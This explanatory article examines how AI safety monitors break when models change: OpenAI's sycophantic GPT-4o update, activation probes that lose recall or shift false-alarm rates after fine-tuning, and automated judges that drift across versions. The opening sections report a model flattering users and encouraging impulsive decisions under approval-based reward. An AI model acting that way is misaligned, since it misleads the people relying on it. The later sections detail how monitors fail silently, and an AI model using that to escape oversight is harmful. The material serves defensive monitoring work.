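Refusal tests would have missed the change OpenAI made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The model kept its name, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

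In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. It gave a longer explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new reward probably pushed the model further towards sycophancy.

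Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations in areas such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of these testers explicitly named sycophancy.

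OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weak evidence because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would tend to do well on that measure.

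The welfare office could make the same mistake. If a resident writes that she assumes her lodger's rent doesn't count as income, a sycophantic model may tell her she is right, and she clicks the thumbs-up. The reply contains none of the phrases that the office's filter blocks, and the model had nothing to refuse. If the office uses residents' ratings to decide which conversations staff should read, this one will get the lowest priority.

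The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old model and controlled which one ChatGPT used. An organisation whose staff relied on ChatGPT had neither the old model nor any control over which one ChatGPT used.

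OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

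OpenAI admitted that its release notes had too little detail, and promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. A deployer would know from such notes when to run its own tests. The notes would probably not have covered sycophancy in April 2025, since OpenAI had no release test for it.

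## Classifiers that read a model's internal states

The welfare office's activation monitor reads the numbers that the model computes while writing, so it might catch a sycophantic reply that a text filter would let through. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) used monitors of this kind to detect attempts to extract private information from an AI agent. The words alone may reveal little about such an attempt, because an insurance agent may be entitled to a detail that nobody else should see, and an attacker can spread a request over several harmless-looking messages.

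The drawback is that an update can change these numbers even if the model goes on writing much the same answers.

### How a linear probe works

Most of the monitors that researchers have tested across updates are linear probes. To build one, the office's contractor starts with a few hundred conversations that caseworkers have labelled harmful (the answer contradicts the city's rules) or harmless. The contractor runs each conversation through the model and saves the activations h from one layer, taken at the last word fragment or averaged over several. For Llama 3.1 8B, h is a list of 4,096 numbers per conversation.

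Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then fits the score s = w · h + b to the labels. The weights w define a direction in 4,096-dimensional space, and the score measures how far the activation h lies along it. Changing the activation at right angles to that direction doesn't change the score.

The contractor still needs a threshold t. It might score 1,000 harmless conversations and choose t so that ten of them score above it, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe's recall at that rate is the share of harmful conversations that score above the same t.

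Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which Sheng and Lu also used to score their predictions of flips. Here it is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC does not depend on the threshold. If an update added 3 to every score, the order of the cases and the AUC would stay the same, but far more harmless conversations could set off the alarm.

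### A rotation in two dimensions

Take a model with only two activations. Harmful cases centre on (2, 0), harmless ones centre on (−2, 0), and the alarm fires when the first number exceeds 1. An update then rotates the whole space by 70 degrees, which moves the harmful centre to

$$(2\cos 70^\circ,\ 2\sin 70^\circ) \approx (0.68,\ 1.88)$$

The first number is now below 1, so a typical harmful case no longer sets off the alarm. The harmless centre has moved to (−0.68, −1.88), and the two centres are still 4 apart. A new probe could separate the classes as well as before, but the old one measures along a direction that no longer matches the line between the centres.

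If the cases in each class scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the alarm catches about 98% of harmful cases before the update and 26% afterwards. The AUC only falls from almost 1 to 0.97, so someone who checked only the AUC would probably keep using a monitor that misses about three-quarters of harmful cases.

Real updates seem to rotate the relevant direction by less than this. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a version trained on answers written by a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, the alarm would still catch about 90% of harmful cases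 after a 35-degree turn.

The AUC fell only slightly or rose. It changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs requests such as killing a Python process with requests such as killing a person. On prompts from another source, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

The rate of false alarms did change, though. At their default threshold, the original models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when run on those models, and 38% to 68% when run on the successors trained from the reasoning model.

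### Fine-tuning and quantization

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested a wider range of monitors. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, froze them, and measured their AUC again after up to twelve kinds of update to each model. There were four monitoring tasks, six layers and five versions of each probe, which gave 2,520 test cells. (The plan was for 2,880, but some quantized versions of Gemma were not available.)

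Duan counted an AUC drop of 0.05 or more as large, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable. Quantization did little damage to the probes, but fine-tuning with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) did much more.

| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUC | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, other methods for weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
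| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter kept separate from the model | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs, and it apparently preserves most of its activations too. Fine-tuning isn't designed to do this, but in most cases it seems to have moved the information that the probes relied on rather than destroyed it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

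The four monitors differed a great deal:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
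| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

The personal-information monitor did worst, but it also started closest to the 0.70 line, and two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the monitor for it. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models on refusals, and the refusal monitor was still the most stable of the four.

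The recall results are more worrying than the AUC results. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by little more than 0.01, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points. A deployer that can tolerate few false alarms would notice the drop in recall much more.

All these probes read the user's prompt. The welfare office's monitor reads the model's answers, which may be riskier. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found an average AUC loss of 0.082 for probes on answers and 0.030 for probes on prompts.

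Duan also tried to predict the damage before measuring it, using facts such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, the predicted ranking of the damage correlated at 0.72 with the true ranking, against 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. For a model absent from that data, which is the situation most deployers would face, the predictor barely beat the table (0.67 against 0.64). Duan proposes using the predictions to decide which monitors to check first, while still treating any fine-tuning as a reason to recheck them.

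The 2,520 cells come from only 21 updated models, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the fine-tuning results effectively come from about eight separate training runs. Both original models are small, and the high-stakes examples are synthetic. Duan modified existing models but did not test replacing one with its developer's next release.

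### When the threshold stops working

Shire and Kim (2026) tested real releases in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and then updated the model without changing the probe or the threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The AUC never moved by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

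In the largest rise, the update from Mistral's base model to its chat version took false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12%. The welfare office would notice that, because its caseworkers would have about 15 times as many harmless conversations to read. Updates from one chat model to the next are closer to what a deployer usually faces, and Shire and Kim tested four:

| Chat model update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
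|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B | 2.3 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen 2 7B to 2.5 7B | 1.0 times | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to 3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

The Mistral update shows how a monitor can fail silently. Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 monthly conversations contain an answer that the rules don't support, and the office's monitor behaved like this one. Before the update, it would flag 74 of them and raise about 99 false alarms. Afterwards, it would flag 37 and raise about 5. The caseworkers' queue would shrink from 173 conversations to 42, and most of those would be real problems, so the monitor would look more accurate even though it caught half as many unsupported answers.

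This happened in only one of the 18 comparisons, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The results also depend on how the probe reads the prompt. When Shire and Kim used only the last position instead of an average over the user's message, false alarms at least halved for the Llama and Qwen updates too.

In most cases, the update changed the average and spread of the harmless scores, so a different share of them exceeded the old threshold. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. The safety training disturbed the threshold five to seven times as much as the general training did. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, though they trained each version only once. If that holds generally, a provider could make a model safer and break the deployer's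 monitor in the same update.

It is unclear why Duan found many large AUC drops when the studies by Shire and Kim and by Tsatsos found almost none. The data may explain part of the difference, since Tsatsos used XSTest, as Duan did for the refusal monitor, which held up best. But Shire and Kim drew on the same collection of prompts as Duan's harmful-request monitor, which had a big drop in over a third of its cells. The other two studies may also have had sturdier probes, because they averaged over several word fragments and chose the layer where the probe worked best, while Duan's probes read a single fragment at six fixed layers. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

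### Noise in place of an update

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a shift of about 1 degree in a model's internal representation is enough to make a safety classifier no better than guessing.

One study ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through two Qwen models. It saved the activations at the last word fragment of each comment, scaled each list of numbers to a length of 1, and trained a classifier on them that reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. It then simulated model updates by adding random noise to the saved numbers, without updating either model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowered the AUC to about 0.50.

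The "1 degree" doesn't match the formula for this noise. The noise goes into each of 896 numbers separately, so its total length is about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the original list, which has length 1, so the angle between the old and new lists is about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A typical number in the list is only about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is more than half its size.

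Sahoo and colleagues compute the same quantity in their appendix. For their signal-to-noise calculation, they multiply 896 by 0.02² to get 0.36, the squared length of the noise. The 1-degree figure fits only a different simulation, which adds one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every comment. Adding the same vector everywhere shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly change their order or the AUC. Yet Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse at the largest setting of that simulation, which their formulas don't explain.

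Tsatsos's measurements suggest that real updates don't act like random noise. If they did, even a 31-degree shift would be alarming. Training on the reasoning model's answers moved the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.79), and the probes still worked about as well. An update seems to move similar prompts together, whereas noise pushes every comment in a different direction. Sahoo and colleagues caution that their noise may not resemble a real update and say they don't know how large real shifts are.

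They also conclude that instruction-tuned models are harder to safeguard than base models. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion weights with an instruction-tuned one of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

The finding about confidence holds up better. When the classifier was doing no better than chance, its average confidence had only fallen from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. A linear classifier's confidence depends on how far the score is from the dividing line, and a disturbance can push a score to the wrong side without bringing it any closer to the line. A real update could do that too, so the welfare office shouldn't rely on a drop in average confidence to detect a failed monitor.

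### Repairing a monitor without new labels

In the two-dimensional example, the obvious repair is to rotate the space back. Duan did something similar, called realignment. It takes a set of unlabelled prompts, runs each one through both the old and the new model, and calculates a matrix A that converts the new activations h′ into approximately the old ones. The old probe then scores the converted numbers:

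$$s = w \cdot (A h') + b$$

Duan tried this on 216 cells. The probes in 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired those in the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the probe above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and came back to 0.71 would have passed. But typical results were much better. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to about 0.86, roughly where they had started.

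However, realignment doesn't reliably restore the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways of calculating the matrix on 27 pairs of updates and test sets, keeping the old threshold. The false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other.

Shire and Kim had more success with a simpler repair, resetting the threshold. The deployer keeps the 1,000 harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, runs them through the new model, and picks a new t that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons where they tried this, the false-alarm rate came back to within about 2% of its target.

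Resetting the threshold doesn't undo the rotation, though. In the two-dimensional example, lowering t from 1 to 0.48 would give a 1% false-alarm rate and catch 66% of harmful cases, whereas rotating the space back would restore the original 98%. Shire and Kim saw a smaller loss in one of the Mistral comparisons, where recall was 71% before the update and 63% after the reset.

The office can also use the stored prompts to help judge whether a monitor needs repair. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold identified 94% of the cases where the alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A check based on AUC identified only 2% of these large changes. The office also has to keep some labelled harmful examples, because harmless prompts can't be used to measure how many harmful cases the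 monitor now misses.

To realign its monitor, the office also needs the old model's activations, which it has to save before the provider shuts that model down or moves an alias without warning.

These repairs require the new model to produce lists of the same length in a comparable layer, which an unrelated model usually doesn't. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the input to the probes. Instead of raw activations, they use the angles between the activations for a new case and those for several hundred fixed reference examples. A rotation doesn't change these angles, so a probe built on them would have kept working after the 70-degree update. The number of angles also stays the same whatever the size of the model.

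On average, probes moved to a different model this way kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. One probe, which predicted whether a safety model would label an answer unsafe, had an AUC of 0.949 on the model it was trained on but 0.864 on other models, even when Bakker and Louizos chose the most transferable source model. Some transfers failed even though the new model clearly contained the information, so the office would have to test a transferred probe on labelled cases before relying on it.

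### Filters that read only text

A filter that reads text avoids most of these problems because it gives the same text the same score whichever model is running. A model change hardly affects a filter on residents' questions, since residents can ask the same things as before. It can affect a filter on the model's answers more, because the new model may phrase its mistakes differently.

The portability may come with some loss of accuracy. Tsatsos compared the probes with a simple classifier that used only sequences of characters in the prompt. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier had 0.73. The gap was smaller on the independent prompts, with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes and 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes were apparently detecting, in part, that a prompt sounded dangerous. A filter built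 on a language model would probably do better than this simple classifier, so the probes' true advantage may be smaller than these gaps.

Probes can also encounter inputs unlike those they were trained on. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes trained on short inputs. A standard probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, because the harmful part was a small share of the text. A redesigned probe that used the highest-scoring short stretch missed 3%. If the welfare office moved to a model that accepts longer inputs and let residents paste in whole letters, its monitor could have the same problem.

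*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) combines the two approaches. It attaches probes to the internal states of a text-reading safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3, not to those of the underlying model. One probe estimates whether a "safe" verdict is wrong, and another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. On one dataset, this raised Llama Guard 3's agreement with the deployer's policy from 86.4% to 92.6%. The system caught 70% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed, but the share of safe items blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%.

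The probes' estimates also serve as an alarm that needs no labels. Sandoval and Topcu tested it by gradually adding a category of harm absent from the probes' training data, ten times for each of ten categories. The probes missed 10.5% to 40.9% of unsafe items, depending on the category. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs in which nothing had changed.

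After each alarm, the system collected labels in batches of 300 and retrained its probes. It repaired 79 of 100 cases within its budget, using a median of 600 labels. A case counted as repaired if the system stayed within five percentage points of its earlier performance. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates improved recall on new cases, so some of the alarms may not have required a repair. In two of the five sequences in which several new categories arrived one after another, the last category never set off the alarm.

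Sandoval and Topcu changed the traffic but not the models. A new underlying model whose wrong answers look unfamiliar could affect a filter in a similar way, but they didn't test that. Their method also needs access to the filter's internal states. A version that used only the filter's confidence score caught 9 to 49 percentage points fewer of the unsafe items the filter had missed. The welfare office could use the full method with a filter it runs itself, but not with one it calls over the internet, such as `omni-moderation-latest`.

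## Automated judges whose own model changes

A judge, like a text filter, needs no access to a model's internal states. But it is a language model too, and its provider can update, redirect or retire it. Suppose the share of answers that the welfare office's judge scores below 3 falls from 6% to 4% in a month. The office's dashboard would look the same whether the assistant had improved or the judge had become more lenient.

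The office can tell the two apart if it has kept some old answers. Saved answers don't change, so if the judge now scores a large set of them higher on average, the judge has changed. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports an extreme case in which three versions of a ChatGPT judge gave the same eight saved outputs average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. The versions may have differed in their instructions, however, and not in the model.

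### A pass mark of 3 out of 4

In this example, a judge scores answers from 0 to 4, with a pass mark of 3. The table shows the scores that this judge and two possible replacements give to four answers. Both replacements give scores half a point higher on average.

| Answer | Old judge | New judge, same order | New judge, different order | Different order, minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
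| B | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| C | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| D | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The old judge passes A and B. A new judge that scores everything half a point higher also passes C, and the office can correct this by subtracting half a point from every score.

The other replacement ranks C above B, perhaps because it gives more weight to a friendly tone and less to accuracy. After the subtraction, it passes A and C. The average score and the number of passes return to their earlier values, so the dashboard looks normal, but residents now receive C while B goes to staff. Changing the pass mark can't fix this, because any mark low enough to pass B also passes C.

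### Three things that can change in a judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured such changes in three pairs of openly downloadable models. They preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, analysis code and main measures before each stage produced any scores. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences, for which human reviewers had already recorded scores and flaws. Forty-eight of the proposals served as reference items, a fixed set for comparing judges, of which 12 were clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

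Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

$$s = g(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here z is the judge's assessment of a proposal on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty, and w is the weight given to each criterion. The offset b raises or lowers every total, and g converts the total into the score the judge outputs. A new version can change the origin (b), which moves all the scores up or down without changing their order. It can change the direction in which the criteria combine (w), which reverses the order of some proposals. It can also lose resolution, when g becomes so flat that good and bad proposals get nearly the same score. Nobody can observe z or w directly, so Zhang and Yang inferred the kind of change from the pattern of scores.

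The table gives shifts in standard deviations, and a positive shift means the new judge is stricter. Separation is the gap between the clean and the flawed reference items, also in standard deviations.

| Update | Shift, reference items | Shift, other proposals | Separation | Tied pairs, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 26% |
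| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 86% |

Two of these three newer judges were more lenient than the older ones, and Gemma's shift on the other proposals was small enough to be chance.

Qwen's change was mostly a shift in the zero point of its scoring scale. A correction fitted on 40 representative proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap between the versions. But even a correction fitted on all the proposals in the main comparison removed less than 8% of the variation in that gap from one proposal to the next.

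The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals differently from the old one. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These shifts nearly cancel out in the average. The new version was probably the better judge, since its scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than those of any other model in the study (a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others). But a pass mark set for the old version would still have let different proposals through.

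The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals when scoring them, giving 93% the same score. Nothing else looked wrong. Its output was in the right format, and each score came with an explanation specific to the proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of flaws, the new version separated clean from flawed proposals better than the old one had. If the welfare office's judge failed like this and gave nearly every answer a 4, few answers would reach the caseworkers, and anyone who spot-checked the explanations would find them sensible.

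The fault depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the spread in scores from 0.31 to between 0.45 and 0.55, still below the old version's 0.94. On 48 code samples, half of them with bugs, the new version was much more lenient than the old one but still told good code from bad. The office would therefore have to test a new judge with its own prompt and residents' questions, because results from another task may not apply.

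Zhang and Yang also tested whether greater knowledge explained the new versions' different scores. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, but this narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Background facts that contained no information about the particular proposal narrowed it at least as much. The test was limited because the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws human reviewers had found, but it suggests that adding general context to a judge's prompt won't restore the old scores.

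Some of the disagreement between versions is random. When the same Qwen judge scored the proposals twice, 24% to 29% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Changing the version added about 12 percentage points to this turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The paper's figures for total turnover are inconsistent. The main results give 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral, but the comparison with repeated runs implies about 52% and 34%. Mistral's turnover means little anyway, because so many proposals tied that its top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks ties.

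### When to recalibrate, rescore or withhold

The study ends with a rule for deciding what to do about a new judge. The deployer scores the reference items with both versions, which takes about 200 judge calls, and asks three questions in order:

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge stopped telling items apart? | Over half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
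| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the level changed? | The versions disagree on pass or fail for over 10% of items | Recalibrate on the reference items |

Zhang and Yang set the rule's thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested it on two new pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash by 0.42. All four models still separated clean proposals from flawed ones. The two GPT models gave different pass-or-fail verdicts on 12.5% of the items, and the two DeepSeek models did so on 16.7%. Zhang and Yang concluded that recalibration was the right response in both cases.

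But these tests applied only the thresholds for resolution and level. The GPT versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, lower than each version's agreement with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Following the table in order would have led to rescoring, both for GPT and for Qwen, whose change the paper treats as mainly one of origin. Taken literally, the rule may hardly ever lead to recalibration.

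On 220 further proposals, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on pass or fail for 32.7%, far more than the reference items had indicated. After the old scores were recalibrated, the two versions still disagreed on 19.1%, though some of that disagreement is random.

Rescoring is probably the safer default for the welfare office, and it needs no new human work because the office still has the several hundred answers that caseworkers graded when it chose its cut-off of 3. It can run the new judge on those answers and choose a new cut-off, or reject the judge if no cut-off catches enough of the bad answers. Any correction for a judge's errors, such as the one Casey and colleagues worked out from human grades, must also be recalculated for the new judge, because it applies only to the version it was measured on.

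In Zhang and Yang's data, about 24 reference items were usually enough to approve a healthy judge, giving the same result as all 48, provided they included both clean and flawed ones. Detecting Mistral's collapse from separation alone took at least 40 items, but checking for identical scores found it sooner. Moving to a judge from another model family calls for more care, because in 12 such comparisons the judges disagreed on pass or fail for up to 59% of proposals.

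### Finding out which one drifted

A deployer that uses an alias may not know when its judge changes, so it has to keep checking. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor for this, in which a cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores 30% of them, and an alarm goes off if quality seems to have fallen. Li added 200 reference items that people had scored beforehand. After every fifth live item, the current strong judge rescores a randomly chosen reference item. The reference items and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can come only from a change in the judge or its prompt.

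The statistics work like a series of bets. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each reference item gives a number

$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1}{2}$$

and g₀ is its average before monitoring began. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each reference item by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages g₀ and the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality puts the chance that a fair bet ever grows a hundredfold at no more than 1%. Li's main test had five quality criteria and bet in both directions on each, which makes ten bets. With the alarm set at 100, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitor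 runs or how often someone looks at it.

Suppose the judge used to match the human scores on average, so g₀ is 0.5, and a new version scores everything 0.2 too low. Then g is 0.4, and with λ at 1 the stake grows by 10% with each reference item. It passes 100 after 49 reference items, or about 245 items of live traffic.

An ordinary significance test doesn't have this protection, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new result, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs on chatbot answers where nothing had changed.

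When the quality alarm goes off, the monitor waits for a set number of items. If the reference items have also raised an alarm by then, it attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the system. The method guarantees only that, when the system alone has changed, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is at most 10%. It sets no limit on the chance of wrongly attributing a change in the judge to the system, because that depends on which alarm goes off first. (Li's conclusion states the guarantee the wrong way round.) With 50 reference items, and one rescored after every 20 items of traffic, the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where the only change was that the judge had become harsher. With 200 reference items, and one rescored after every five items of traffic, it made this mistake in none of the runs on the chatbot answers and in 5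 of 60 runs on a second dataset of text summaries.

Li also tested two real changes to the judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored up to 0.07 higher on most criteria. The monitor detected this in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, partly because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. The other change gave the same judge a stricter prompt, which could set off the quality alarm. With a waiting period of 300 items, the monitor correctly reported a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. Half of those runs also included a real drop in quality. Li's method is designed to report "judge" in such cases, so a deployer that gets this verdict still has to check the system after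 dealing with the judge.

The welfare office should worry more about a lenient judge than a harsh one, since harsh scores only give caseworkers extra work. An alarm for falling scores can't detect leniency, and lenient scores can even hide a decline in the assistant, but the reference items would show that the judge had become lenient.

When benefit rules change, some of the human scores on the reference answers become wrong, and the office has to grade those answers again. The reference answers also come from the old assistant. If a new underlying model writes longer and more confident answers, the judge may overrate them while scoring the old answers exactly as before, and neither of Li's alarms would go off. The office therefore needs people to grade some new answers whenever the assistant's model changes, even if the judge stays the same.

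### Newer judges and better judges

Replacing a judge may be worth the trouble if the new one makes fewer mistakes, but deployers can't assume it will. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion weights, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On three of their datasets, Yang and colleagues had the judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with human ones. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next clearly improved accuracy, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. On a deliberately tricky dataset, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

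None of the nine MiniMax steps made a statistically significant difference, and accuracy never moved by more than 2.2 points. The releases may still have judged individual items differently, since negative and positive flips can cancel out.

The better judges were still biased, but less so. The latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3. Taking a majority vote from repeated runs of the same judge barely helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 raised its accuracy on the tricky dataset from 46.3% to 48.2%.

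Judging is especially hard when nobody can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do, using 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers agreed with the recorded preferences an estimated 77% of the time. No model came close to that rate. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models on general benchmarks, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even the lowest score, about 41%, doesn't show that a model is worse than guessing.

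A model that judges research proposals poorly can still do research well. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve it. Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human experts with less than half the computing power. Those tasks have measurable outcomes, though, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a model that does well on them will also grade open-ended answers well.

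A judge's settings can matter as well as its version. Fable 5 scored 48% on TASTE at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. Chance could explain part of the gap, but a provider that lowers the default effort, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in March 2026, might weaken a judge without changing its model. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

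The human preferences behind *TASTE* are open to question too. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion, and the researchers initially had only about six minutes per proposal. Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgements in which they felt strong confidence, and agreement was higher still for pairs with a large difference in score.

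The welfare office could have its caseworkers discuss their grades in the same way before using them as reference scores. But it should be careful about keeping only the answers on which everyone agrees. Those are mostly clear cases, far from the cut-off, so a new judge could grade all of them correctly and still decide the borderline answers differently.

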